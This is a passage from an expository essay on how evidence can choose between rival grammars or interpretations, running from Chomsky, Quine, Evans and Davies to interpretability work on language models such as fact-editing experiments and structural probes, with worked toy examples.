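| Tense, Perfect, Progressive | The dogs had been chasing cats |
| Tense, Modal, Perfect, Progressive | The dogs might have been chasing cats |

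A separate rule for each sequence would take twenty symbols in total, not counting the "Aux" on the left of each rule. If parentheses mark an optional element, one rule with four symbols covers all eight:

Aux → Tense (Modal) (Perfect) (Progressive)

It is tempting to conclude that the short rule is better because it is simpler. But the saving depends on the parentheses. Chomsky compares the English list with an invented one, whose six sequences also add up to twenty symbols:

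- Tense, Modal, Perfect, Progressive
- Modal, Perfect, Progressive, Tense
- Perfect, Progressive, Tense, Modal
- Progressive, Tense, Modal, Perfect
- Tense, Perfect
- Modal, Progressive

This list has a pattern too, since each of the first four sequences is the previous one with its first element moved to the end. Parentheses can't express this. But suppose we replace parentheses with a ring notation, in which ⟨A B C D⟩ means "go once around the ring, starting anywhere". The ring abbreviates the four long sequences to four symbols, and the two short ones add four more.

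| | With parentheses | With rings |
|---|---|---|
| English list | 4 symbols | 20 symbols |
| Invented list | 20 symbols | 8 symbols |

So the English auxiliary is simple in one notation and complicated in the other, and we can't choose between the notations by simplicity alone. For Chomsky, the right notation is the one that matches how children generalize. A child who has heard only some of the eight English sequences should go on to accept the rest, including "might have been chasing". Children shouldn't generalize by rotation. After hearing "yesterday John arrived" and "John arrived yesterday", they don't conclude that "arrived yesterday John" is also English.

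The saving of sixteen symbols is evidence for the rule if learners prefer grammars that are short in this notation, and not if they generalize in some other way. But Chomsky supported the claim about children with informal examples like the one about John, not with a study of what children do with incomplete data.

He also warned against judging a rule by itself, since a change that shortens one part of a grammar may lengthen another. The only attempt he knew of to evaluate a large part of a grammar was his own, from 1951. He showed that swapping any two neighboring rules made that grammar worse, but a more drastic reorganization might still have improved it.

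An evaluation measure of this kind compares only grammars written within the same theory, so counting symbols is of little help in settling disputes between theories. Chomsky considers whether the rules of a grammar should apply in a fixed order, and says it is meaningless to call either answer simpler in an absolute sense. The choice depends on which theory provides descriptively adequate grammars for real languages, or comes closer to explaining how children learn them.

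The same argument applies to a researcher who prefers the shorter of two interpretation functions for a network. Shortness is evidence about the network only if there is reason to think training favors whatever is short in the researcher's notation.

### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, doubted that there was any fact for such evidence to bear on. He imagined boys at one Danish school learning English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and boys at another learning it from a modern one. The two grammars are weakly equivalent ("extensionally equivalent" in Quine's terms), and all the boys end up sounding alike.

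Both grammars fit all the boys, because both correctly describe how they talk. But each grammar guides only the half who learned its rules and can state them. Both grammars also fit native speakers of English, but on Quine's definition neither guides them, because they never learned either one.

Chomsky holds that native speakers follow rules they can't state, and that one of two grammars that generate the same sentences may be the correct one because it contains those rules. He therefore needs a kind of rule-following that is more than fitting a rule but doesn't require being able to state it. Quine accepted unconscious rule-following if it only meant fitting, as when a falling stone follows the law of falling bodies. In that sense, an English speaker follows every grammar that yields the right sentences. Quine asked what else unconscious rule-following could be, and how anyone could find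 out whether speakers do it.

Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. We could ask native speakers which division is correct. But Quine pointed out that if we don't know what makes a division correct, we don't understand our own question and can't be sure what their answers mean. He called this a "warped circle".

Quine also offered an explanation of why linguists draw trees. The philosopher Peter Geach had noted that "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald" contains the words "Plato was bald", though those words don't form a genuine part of the sentence. A grammarian who marks the genuine parts can state the rules for building longer sentences more easily. Quine accepted this as a good reason to use trees, but it doesn't follow that speakers have the same trees in mind.

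In this paper, Quine allowed that further inquiry might convince him that a grammar guides native speakers, provided that somebody made the criteria clear. He suggested looking at whether speakers are disposed to accept certain inferences, or certain ways of transforming a sentence, that fit one grammar better than the other.

Some of Chomsky's examples seem to meet this demand. English speakers don't infer that Plato was bald from Geach's sentence, and they draw different inferences from sentences with "persuaded" and "expected". The grammars for lists of animals differed in a similar way, because their bracketings made "Ann keeps dogs and cats or mice" true in different circumstances. "Dogs chase cats" is a harder case, since it means the same thing on either bracketing. To choose between [dogs [chase cats]] and [[dogs chase] cats], we need evidence further removed from the sentence itself.

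### What else could count as evidence

Much of Chomsky's reply was already in the 1965 book, which says that the data from one language will never be enough to determine its grammar. He proposed using evidence from other languages too. Suppose that two grammars account equally well for everything English speakers say and judge, but one of them uses a type of rule that would make Japanese impossible to learn if children learning Japanese had to consider it. If all children start with the same capacity for language, then children learning English don't consider such rules either, and the evidence from Japanese counts against that grammar of English.

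This works only if linguists can identify the same construction in different languages. Quine gave the example of someone who reports that every language studied so far has subjects and predicates. If that person found them by translating English sentences and pointing to the results, the pattern may have come from the translation. To use Japanese as evidence about English subjects, a linguist needs a test for subjects that doesn't start from English. (Quine had a more general argument that translation itself is indeterminate, which is discussed below.)

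By 1980 Chomsky's list of relevant evidence also included psycholinguistic experiments, neurology and clinical studies of language disability. Fortis (2023), in *Generative complexity and psycholinguistics*, quotes him saying there is "no distinction of epistemological category" among these sources. Reaction times and judgments about sentences both bear on whether a theory is true, and which is better evidence depends on the state of the field.

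In 1986 Chomsky answered Quine directly, in a passage that Johnson discusses. Chemists accept a structure for benzene because the best theory of its behavior includes it. Chomsky argued that we should likewise conclude that certain rules guide a speaker, Jones, if the best theory of how he speaks includes them. Adger (2021), in *What are Linguistic Representations?*, similarly treats noun phrases and tense as real features of the brain, described abstractly.

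This is the evidential reading of explanatory power, applied to a speaker instead of a network. I find it a good reply to anyone who thinks linguistics needs special justification for positing unobserved structure. It helps less with Quine's request for criteria, because it doesn't specify what has to be true of Jones for a rule to guide him. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies proposed causal conditions for this, which the next section discusses.

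The reply also assumes that one theory will be best, whereas Johnson expects ties and looks to what the tied grammars have in common.

Fortis is more suspicious of Chomsky's appeal to every kind of evidence. He reads it as a way to claim psychological reality for grammars while keeping psychologists out of linguists' work. In support, he notes that Chomsky's own arguments still relied almost entirely on judgments about invented sentences, even when the subject was how children learn.

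Chomsky used an example to argue that speakers don't analyze sentences by analogy. Dropping the object from "John ate an apple" gives "John ate", which means that John ate something or other. By analogy, a learner who compared "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" with "John is too stubborn to talk to" should take the latter to mean that John won't talk to somebody or other. In fact it means that he is too stubborn for anyone to talk to him. Fortis answers that, according to Michael Tomasello's research, children learn constructions piecemeal and find general patterns only gradually, so they would be unlikely to draw an analogy between such different constructions. The example counts against theories in which learners compare any two sentences that look alike, but few theories of analogy assume that they do.

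### The derivational theory of complexity

In the 1960s, psychologists ran experiments to test transformational grammar, Chomsky's theory at the time. In this theory, a sentence has two levels of structure. Its deep structure represents how the parts are related, for example who chased whom, and its surface structure corresponds to the words in the order we hear them. Rules called transformations convert deep structure into surface structure.

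The derivational theory of complexity holds that a sentence is harder to process the more transformations its derivation contains. *Syntacticians have effectively used just one kind of probe (2014)*, a generative linguist's blog post, recalls the idea as simple and appealing, though it also calls the theory "now infamous". In early versions of the grammar, both passive and negative sentences required an extra transformation. If each transformation takes a fixed amount of time and people perform them one after another, the times should add up:

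| Sentence | Extra transformations | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| The dogs chased the cats | None | $t$ |
| The cats were chased by the dogs | Passive | $t + p$ |
| The dogs didn't chase the cats | Negative | $t + n$ |
| The cats weren't chased by the dogs | Both | $t + p + n$ |

The first results were encouraging. According to Fortis's history, Miller and McKean found in 1964 that people took about as long to turn an active sentence into a passive one whether or not it was negative. Making a sentence both passive and negative took about as long as the two separate changes added together. But participants were converting sentences, so their times may reflect that task more than ordinary understanding. In 1965 Savin and Perchonock measured memory instead, and found that sentences with more transformations left people less room for other material.

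Exceptions then began to accumulate. In 1966 Slobin found that people responded as quickly to some passives as to the corresponding active sentences, such as "The flowers are being watered by the girl", where only the girl could be doing the watering. "The boy was hit by the girl" doesn't have this advantage, because either child could have hit the other.

A year later, Fodor and Garrett reported that some sentences are easier to understand when their derivations have more transformations. "The first shot the tired soldier the mosquito bit fired missed" is hard to understand, but it is easier than the same sentence without "first" and "tired", even though the adjectives add transformations. The adjectives presumably help readers work out which noun goes with which verb.

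People also typically took longer to respond to true negative sentences than to false ones. "Seven isn't even" (true) and "Six isn't even" (false) have the same derivation, and so the same number of transformations. A difference in response time between them therefore can't come from the grammar. Psychologists suggested that we normally use a negative to deny something that somebody might believe, and they added steps for judging truth to their models.

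The conflict also went deeper, because an economical description turned out to be a poor guide to mental effort. Transformations let linguists describe related sentences economically by deriving one from the structure of another. For example, they derived "It is obvious that Fred loves Mary" from a structure like that of "That Fred loves Mary is obvious". But the derived sentence is easier to process, so if speakers really perform the derivation, they start from something difficult to reach something easy.

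The results were hard to interpret because linguists kept revising the grammar. "The dogs didn't chase the cats" contains a form of "do" that the active affirmative sentence lacks. Critics objected that Miller and McKean should have counted the insertion of "do" as another transformation, in which case the neat sums in their response times no longer supported the theory. After Chomsky revised the theory in 1965, defenders could again count the same response times as support, now for the new version's differences in the complexity of deep structures.

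Later experiments didn't support the original idea. In *Grammatical simplicity or performative efficiency?* (1980), participants changed sentences into other patterns, and their response times didn't clearly follow the grammar's predictions.

### What the failure refuted

Many psychologists took these results as a reason to give up on transformational grammar. In *The role of grammars in models of language use*, Berwick and Weinberg (1983) argue that this was a mistake, because the experiments tested the grammar together with two assumptions. One was that the parser, the mental system that works out a sentence's structure, performs its operations one at a time. The other, which they call type transparency, was that the grammar's rules correspond directly to the parser's operations.

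If the parser can do several things at once, the total time no longer has to equal the sum of the times its operations take. For example, if a passive requires an extra operation lasting 50 milliseconds, and the parser performs it during another operation that lasts 80, the parser does more work in the same total time. Berwick and Weinberg describe a parser that closely follows a transformational grammar, and show that it can match the relevant data if some of its operations run in parallel.

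Type transparency also comes in different strengths. On the strictest version, a derivation with four transformations takes the parser exactly four operations. A looser version requires only that longer derivations take more operations, so five steps in the grammar might become seven or eight in the parser. Joan Bresnan, who in 1978 proposed a grammar without a transformational component, asked for different types of rules to correspond to different types of processing. Fodor, Bever and Garrett concluded that listeners recover the structures that transformational grammar describes, but without using transformations. Chomsky required the least, only that the parser assign the structures the grammar specifies, by any method.

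A looser connection protects the grammar from unfavorable results, but it also weakens the support from favorable ones. If Chomsky is right about the connection, even a perfect match between derivations and response times could have reflected only the parser. Berwick and Weinberg accept that this applies to their own side, and conclude that the parsing evidence available in 1983 was neutral between transformational grammar and Bresnan's alternative. To choose between them, one would need an independently plausible theory of mental computation that predicts the data more naturally with one grammar than with the other.

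I think they are right that the experiments didn't refute transformational grammar, but their defense would be more convincing with separate evidence for the parallel parser. They argue that it is a reasonable design for language use, but they don't show that people have it. If researchers can choose the parser after seeing the response times, almost any grammar can be reconciled with them.

### Why several frameworks still coexist

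Generative grammarians have been most successful at establishing facts about sentences that every theory has to explain, such as the difference between "persuade" and "expect". A framework may describe this difference with deep structures, with information in the verbs' dictionary entries, or in some other way, but no serious framework can treat the two verbs alike.

Claims about structure have been less stable. In 1965 Chomsky wrote that all known considerations supported a flat structure for phrases like "young, old, and middle-aged voters". In his more recent theories, Merge combines two items at a time, so a list of three would ordinarily have an inner grouping. Linguists revised the analysis of lists mainly to make the general theory simpler, rather than because of new evidence about lists.

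Uhlenbeck's grouping is also still in use. In "Dogs chase, and foxes avoid, cats", the words "dogs chase" and "foxes avoid" are joined by "and", which normally joins units. Combinatory categorial grammar, a framework associated with Mark Steedman, therefore treats them as units and allows [[dogs chase] cats] alongside the traditional grouping. Most other frameworks keep the traditional grouping and explain the sentence differently, for example by treating "cats" as missing from the first half. Deciding between these analyses requires comparing how each framework handles many other constructions.

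Fortis writes that linguists still have not reached a consensus among theories. This is partly because an evaluation measure can't rank grammars from different theories, a limitation Chomsky himself pointed out. Frameworks also differ over which data a grammar should account for. Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge with limited memory and many distractions. The distinction is reasonable because a grammar shouldn't have to predict slips of the tongue, but the psychologist Judith Greene warned in 1972 that it lets linguists count convenient results as evidence about the grammar and attribute inconvenient ones to performance.

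Institutions probably also influenced which grammars linguists chose. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Chomsky and his allies were in a bitter dispute with the generative semanticists, who wanted to derive sentences from representations of their meaning. Fortis notes that Chomsky's side had more institutional power and a steady supply of textbooks, while the generative semanticists had announced a textbook that never appeared. These differences aren't evidence about which grammar of English is right. The generative semanticists lost, but some of their ideas later returned in formal semantics, cognitive linguistics and generative grammar itself.

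The surviving frameworks often have more in common than their notations suggest. Both a transformational grammar and Bresnan's must explain why the cats are the ones being chased in "The cats were chased by the dogs". In the transformational grammar of 1965, "the cats" starts out as the object of "chase" and moves to the front. In Bresnan's, a rule in the lexicon, the speaker's mental dictionary, relates "chase" to a passive form whose subject has the same role as the active verb's object. Speakers' judgments about who is chasing whom fit both accounts, so we can't use them to determine whether "the cats" moved.

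## Tying an interpretation to causal structure

Quine had asked what it could mean for a grammar to guide speakers who can't state its rules. In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans offered an answer. Two theories of a language may reach the same results by different steps, but the causes inside a speaker may be organized like the steps of only one. If so, that theory is the right one for that speaker. Evans was writing about theories of meaning, but one can apply the same test to syntax and to neural networks.

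The proposal also supplies the fact that the evidential reading of explanatory power needs, namely how the network's causes are organized.

### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names ("a", "b" and so on) and ten predicates ("F", "G" and so on). Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while "F" means "is bald" and "G" means "is happy", so "Fa" means that John is bald.

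The simplest theory of this language is a list of 100 axioms, or basic statements, one for each sentence. One axiom is that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, and another is that "Ga" is true if and only if John is happy.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, contrasts the list with a theory that has only 21 axioms. Ten of them cover the names, ten cover the predicates, and one covers the way they combine:

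- "a" denotes John (and similarly for the other names).
- An object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald (and similarly for the other predicates).
- A sentence joining a name to a predicate is true if and only if the object the name denotes satisfies the predicate.

Under the combination axiom, "Fa" is true if and only if the object that "a" denotes satisfies "F". That object is John, and an object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald, so "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The other 99 sentences work the same way. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so we can't use speakers' judgments about meaning to decide between them.

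Brevity favors the theory with 21 axioms over the list of 100 only because the language has enough names and predicates. For $n$ names and $m$ predicates, the list needs $nm$ axioms and its rival needs $n + m + 1$, so with one name and one predicate, the list has one axiom and the rival has three. Williams (2012) points out in *Davidson on reference* that in a language this small the list also uses fewer concepts, because it never mentions what a name refers to.

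Evans had a different reason for his preference. He thought that each axiom describes a disposition to make certain judgments, and that each disposition depends on a state in the speaker that causes those judgments. The list attributes 100 such states to a speaker, while the 21-axiom theory, as Evans read it, attributes 20, one for each word. Two of these states help cause the speaker's response to any given sentence, and the state for "a" helps cause the responses to all ten sentences containing "a".

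Evans called these states tacit knowledge, but he didn't think they were beliefs. Wright explains why with Evans's example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. A person who believes a food is poisonous might avoid it, keep it away from their family, or eat a little every day to build up resistance, depending on their other beliefs and desires. The rat can only avoid the food. A speaker's state for "a" is more like the rat's, because it only helps the speaker understand sentences containing "a". We can therefore ask what a network tacitly knows without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

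### Learning, forgetting and revising

We can arrange the sentences in a grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. If speakers have a separate state for every sentence, the cells are independent, but if they have a state for every word, the cells in a row or column share a common cause.

Whether speakers have a state for each word or a state for each sentence makes a difference when they learn a new word. Suppose they learn that an eleventh name, "k", stands for Kate. Speakers with a state for each word can then understand ten sentences they have never heard, while speakers with a state for each sentence have to learn those ten one at a time.

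Forgetting follows the same pattern. A speaker with word states who forgets what "a" stands for loses ten sentences. If the speaker also forgets what "F" means, only nine more are lost, because "Fa" is already gone, which makes 19 in total. A speaker with sentence states could lose any 19 sentences, and would lose exactly these only by coincidence.

Or suppose that speakers think "F" means "is bald" when it really means "is bold". Speakers with a state for each word can correct all ten sentences containing "F" at once, while speakers with a state for each sentence may correct "Fa" and go on thinking that "Fb" means that Harry is bald.

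Evans regarded patterns of learning and loss as strong evidence, though he thought a satisfactory neurophysiology would be decisive. Wright disagrees about the neurophysiology, because scientists would need evidence about learning and loss to choose between neurophysiological theories. He adds that the philosophers who built theories of meaning had used no such evidence.

Wright also noticed that Evans's theory has 21 axioms but only 20 states. On Evans's definition, having the state for "a" means being disposed to judge sentences containing "a" correctly if one understands the predicate. Anyone with all 20 states already knows how to combine names with predicates, so the combination axiom describes no further ability.

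This suggests a third theory, with 20 axioms, which builds the method of combination into each predicate. Under its axiom for "F", a sentence joining "F" to any name is true if and only if whatever the name denotes is bald. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosophy blog post, Martin Davies distinguished the two short theories by how speakers would revise their interpretations. Suppose speakers discover that sentences in this language are about yesterday, so that "Fa" means that John was bald yesterday. One revision corrects all 100 sentences if speakers have a separate state for combination, but they need ten revisions if each predicate has its own instructions for combining.

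The table gives the number of sentences that a single change affects:

| Change | 100 axioms | 20 axioms | 21 axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about a new name | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Forgetting about an old name | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Revising the meaning of a predicate | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Revising how words combine | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Philosophers call the requirement behind these predictions the mirror constraint. One way to write it is to let $A(s)$ be the set of axioms a theory uses to derive the meaning of sentence $s$, and $C(s)$ the set of internal states that cause the speaker's response to $s$. The theory mirrors the speaker if there is a one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of axioms with states such that

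$$C(s) = \pi(A(s)) \quad \text{for every sentence } s$$

In other words, sentences whose derivations share an axiom must have responses that share a cause, and the other way around.

### Davies's conditions

Davies saw that a speaker could show the expected pattern of loss without having a state for each word. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes his example of a speaker who has memorized the list and stores the 100 meanings in a ten-by-ten block of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells working. If one kind flows along the rows and the other along the columns, blocking a single channel makes the speaker forget the meanings of ten sentences that share a word, even though the channels have nothing to do with what the words mean.

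The difference appears when the speaker corrects the cell for "Fa". The nutrients keep flowing as before, and "Fb" keeps its old meaning. Davies concluded that the shared cause must be sensitive to the information it helps to process.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the possibility of another nutrient story that imitates revision too. But such a mechanism would have to respond to a change in "Fa" by carrying the new meaning of "F" to every cell in the column, so that "Fb" came to mean that Harry is bold and "Fc" came to mean the same of the next person, while leaving the meanings of the names unchanged. It would then seem to do everything a state for "F" has to do.

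In 1990 Davies set out general conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule, which Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains and applies to language models. Like Chomsky, he wanted something between stating a rule and merely fitting it. There are three conditions:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must represent something. In Evans's language, the inputs are sentences and the outputs are judgments about John, Harry and the others.
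- **Causal systematicity.** Where inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a common mechanism must produce the outputs. For example, one mechanism should contribute to all ten judgments about John.
- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs that share the pattern must have a physical property in common that engages the mechanism, as the shape of the letter "a" might do for a reader. ("Syntactic" refers here to this physical property, not to grammar.)

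The main condition is causal systematicity. Syntactic structure explains how the system could meet it, because some property of the input has to activate the right mechanism.

### Can a neural network meet them?

Davies thought that the connectionist neural networks of his time would fail the condition of syntactic structure. Such a network can represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with context. "Coffee" gets a somewhat different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to all the patterns, nothing ensures that the same mechanism processes them, so there is no reason to expect causal systematicity either.

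Budding argues that this requirement is too strict. She thinks it is enough for a language model to place inputs with similar meanings close together in its vector space, because nearby vectors tend to be processed similarly. She attributes this mostly to the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors.

For a single word, a transformer may not need even the weaker condition. It typically looks up the same vector for "coffee" every time the token occurs, and the vectors only diverge in later layers as the model adds context. Budding's version is more useful for those later states and for similar inputs that use different words. But closeness guarantees less than a shared property does. In the toy network, function D made the word with the largest first number the root of the tree. If one word's first number is 0.80, changing another's from 0.79 to 0.81 is enough to move the root. Budding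 accepts that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways, and relies on indirect evidence from experiments that alter the model.

In her main example, a 2022 study, Meng and colleagues tried to find where GPT-J, an early language model, stored facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer predicted "Paris", then restored activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. The results pointed to feed-forward modules in the middle layers. A feed-forward module is the part of a block that processes each position's vector separately, after attention has combined information across positions.

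Next, they edited the weights of one of these modules to make the model associate the Eiffel Tower with Rome, for example. If the model had memorized each prompt separately, the edit should have changed only its answer to the prompt they had used. Instead, the change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly didn't affect answers about unrelated facts. Budding concludes that the module works as a common cause of the answers, and that there is preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in at least some language models.

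The experiment counts against the view that the model relies on a list of memorized prompts. It is less clear whether it finds anything like Evans's states for words. Meng and colleagues changed a single fact, the Eiffel Tower's location, and tested the change with different wordings, so a model with a separate state for every fact could pass. To find the equivalent of a word axiom, one would have to look for a shared cause of the model's answers about different facts, such as the tower's location, height and age.

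The example prompts that Budding gives for this fact also all contain the words "Eiffel Tower", and the edit acts at the last token of the name. The model may therefore be responding to the name rather than to the similarity in meaning. A prompt that described the tower without naming it would be a better test of her weaker condition.

Budding has reservations of her own. In 2023 Hase and colleagues found that editing other places in a network worked about as well as editing the place where the first stage of Meng's method had located a fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the network normally stores the fact in the edited place. The same units may also serve several purposes, so changing one fact may disturb others. She thinks it's reasonable to expect tacit knowledge in newer models too, but her evidence comes from GPT-J.

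### Which rivals can causal structure separate?

The mirror constraint works best against the list, which may seem easy to rule out anyway. Williams points out that a list of sentences about named individuals can't even account for "something runs", since the thing that runs may have no name, and no linguist believes that speakers know English as a list of sentences. But memorization is a serious possibility for a network, so a test that can detect it is useful.

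The constraint can sometimes also separate rival interpretations that differ more subtly, as it did with the theories of 20 and 21 axioms. For example, "dogs chase cats" could be grouped as [dogs [chase cats]] or [[dogs chase] cats]. If a network has a state for the unit "chase cats", that state should help to produce its responses to both "dogs chase cats" and "foxes chase cats". If it has a state for "dogs chase" instead, that state should help to produce its responses to both "dogs chase cats" and "dogs chase mice".

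But a left-to-right model links the last pair whatever its grammar, because its vectors at "dogs" and "chase" are the same in both sentences. Changing those vectors can alter its responses to both sentences, so a careless test would find support for [[dogs chase] cats] in any such model. A researcher could avoid this by comparing that effect with the effect of changing the vectors for other opening words that no grammar treats as a unit. Only a difference between the two effects would be evidence of grouping.

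Some rival interpretations also share all their causal predictions. Williams discusses a "twisted" theory in which the name "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend, Beth. To compensate, "runs" applies to the best friend of anyone who runs. "Asa runs" is then true if and only if Beth is the best friend of someone who runs. If everyone has exactly one best friend and no two people share one, this condition holds exactly when Asa runs.

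Any one-to-one mapping $f$ of individuals onto individuals can be used to build a twisted theory. A name that refers to $x$ in the ordinary theory refers to $f(x)$ in the twisted one, and the twisted theory's predicates undo the change. Both theories have the same truth conditions, the same number of axioms, and the same set of sentences depending on each axiom. If a speaker forgets "Asa", both theories predict the loss of the same ten sentences. If the speaker revises "runs", both predict the same ten corrections. The mirror constraint can establish that there is a state for "Asa", but not whether the state is about Asa or Beth.

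This is a bigger problem for theories of reference than for syntax. Consistently swapping the labels "subject" and "object" in a grammar changes only the notation, but the twisted theory appears to make a different claim about whom a name refers to. A syntactic tree also specifies which words belong together, and this affects which sentences should change together.

Wright raises a related objection. We could keep the list of 100 meanings and add a purely causal note, for example that a single state is involved in the response to every sentence containing "a". The list would then predict the same losses as the 21-axiom theory without any axioms about words, so we would need some other reason to prefer a theory that has them.

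One reply is that the note lets us predict which sentences will change together, but not what they will change to. Suppose "a" comes to stand for Carl instead of John. To predict that "Fa" will now mean that Carl is bald, we have to add that the state supplies the person the sentence is about. That addition plays the same role as an axiom for "a". Likewise, an interpretation of a network has to let us predict what will happen to each sentence when a state takes a different value, and knowing that the state affects many sentences isn't enough for that.

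### Approximate matches and the choice of parts

Real networks seldom match a theory exactly. Suppose that disabling one state in a network trained on Evans's language disrupts nine of the ten sentences containing "a", along with two of the other ninety. The 21-axiom theory is wrong about three sentences out of 100. The list, which predicts that only one sentence will fail, is wrong about ten. It seems reasonable to say that the 21-axiom theory mirrors this network better, though strictly speaking neither mirrors it.

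This helps less the closer two rivals are. Suppose one short theory predicts that a single change to how words combine will affect 10 sentences, and the other predicts 100. If the change affects 55, the result is exactly halfway between the two predictions. A supporter of the proposal can accept that matching is a matter of degree and that sometimes no theory matches much better than its rivals. Accepting this means giving up the idea that every network has one correct description at this level of detail, but it doesn't affect the clearer cases.

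Wright suggests a looser connection. He compares a theory of meaning to a program describing how pigeons find their way home, which explains how a mechanism could turn information about its surroundings into a direction of flight. The pigeon has to embody the information in the program, but it needn't have a separate physical state for each axiom. This looser connection suits networks that spread information over many units, but it gives up some of the predictions in the table, which depended on matching axioms with states one to one. It also requires an account of what it is for a system to embody information, which Wright says is urgently needed.

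A harder problem is how to divide a network into states in the first place. Suppose a tiny network numbers the names from 1 to 10 and the predicates from 1 to 10. It doesn't store the name number $x$ and the predicate number $y$ separately, but stores their sum and difference:

$$u = x + y, \qquad v = x - y$$

For the third name with the fifth predicate, $u$ is 8 and $v$ is −2. If we raise $u$ by 2, the network represents the fourth name with the sixth predicate, so both words change. If we looked at $u$ and $v$ only one at a time, we would find no separate state for names or predicates. But if we raise both $u$ and $v$ by 1, we get the fourth name with the fifth predicate, so only the name changes. Names and predicates therefore have separate states here if a combination of stored numbers can count as a state.

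There is a good case for allowing this, since our ability to change the name and keep the predicate is a fact about the network. But, as with Chalmers's components, a sufficiently generous definition of "state" would allow the same thing for a memorized list. A network might give each of the 100 sentences an arbitrary code number, such as 37 for "Fa" and 82 for "Fb". With a table of all the codes, we could define "the name part" of 37 as "a", and then "change the name" by replacing 37 with 82. The network would respond with the meaning of "Fb", as the 21-axiom theory predicts, even though it had stored only a list.

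The table makes this work, much as the parser did all the grammar for the interpretation W. In the sum-and-difference network, two short equations give the name and predicate for every sentence. If we had found those equations using only 20 sentences, they would still work on the other 80. A table made from 20 code numbers can't be used to find the name and predicate for the remaining 80. So we should require a division into parts to predict the effects of changes on sentences that weren't used to choose it. The same requirement applies to causal abstraction, discussed below. If several divisions meet it and imply different structures, the mirror constraint doesn't determine which to use, and we need some other reason to prefer one.

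## Reading grammatical structure out of activations

Researchers who look for grammar in a language model usually take sentences that linguists have analyzed and train a probe to recover the analyses from the model's states. Probes have recovered parts of speech, subjects and large parts of syntax trees. But a second probe can sometimes recover a rival tree from the same states, so the result depends partly on which tree the researchers looked for.

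### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a network's states distinguish nouns from verbs. We run the network on sentences from a treebank and record the vector at every word in one layer. We pair each vector with the treebank's label for the word, and train a linear probe on, say, 80% of the sentences, without changing the network's weights. For each label, the probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. It predicts the label with the highest total. We then count how many of its predictions are correct in the other 20% of the sentences.

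The toy network's rule for nouns, which compared the second number with the first, was already a linear probe, with weights of −1 and 1.

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. If 60% of the words are nouns, a probe can score 60% by predicting "noun" for every vector. Researchers therefore train the same probe on vectors that should lack the grammatical property, such as those of a network with random weights, and compare the scores.

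### Trees as distances

A tree is harder to predict than a label, because it relates all the words of a sentence to one another. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) handles this by turning trees into distances. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In the dependency tree for "dogs chase cats", each noun is one link from the verb and two links from the other noun. The distances determine which words are linked, since two words are linked exactly when their distance is one.

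The structural probe is a matrix $B$, a grid of numbers that turns each state $h$ into a new and usually shorter vector $Bh$. The probe's prediction for words $i$ and $j$ is the squared distance between their new vectors:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $B$ to minimize the average difference, over all pairs of words, between these predictions and the distances in the treebank. The same $B$ is used for every sentence.

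We can work through a small case by hand. Take another tiny network, again with invented numbers:

| Word | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| chase | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cats | 0 | 1 | 6 |

To get the squared distance between two words, we subtract their vectors, square the differences and add them up. For "dogs" and "cats" this gives $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$, and for "dogs" and "chase" it gives $1 + 0 + 16 = 17$. The two nouns are close together because their third numbers are similar, so the original distances look nothing like the tree. Now let

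$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix keeps the first two numbers and drops the third, so "dogs" becomes (1, 0), "chase" becomes (0, 0) and "cats" becomes (0, 1). The new distances match the tree exactly:

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before $B$ | Squared distance after $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 26 | 1 |
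| dogs, cats | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Hewitt and Manning drew a tree from the predictions by choosing the links that connect all the words with the smallest total distance. Here those links join "dogs" to "chase" and "chase" to "cats", for a total of 2, while either alternative totals 3.

But a different matrix fits a different tree just as well:

$$B' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

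With $B'$, "dogs" becomes (1, −1), "chase" stays at (0, 0) and "cats" becomes (0, −1). The squared distance is 2 between "dogs" and "chase" and 1 between each other pair. These distances match the odd dependency tree from before, in which "chase" depends on "cats" and "cats" depends on "dogs".

Testing on new sentences might not rule out $B'$. If the network gives the subject, verb and object of every three-word sentence the same first two numbers as here, $B'$ will return its odd tree for every such sentence. Success on new sentences shows that the network arranges its states systematically, but we can read either tree from that arrangement, and our treebank determines which one we get.

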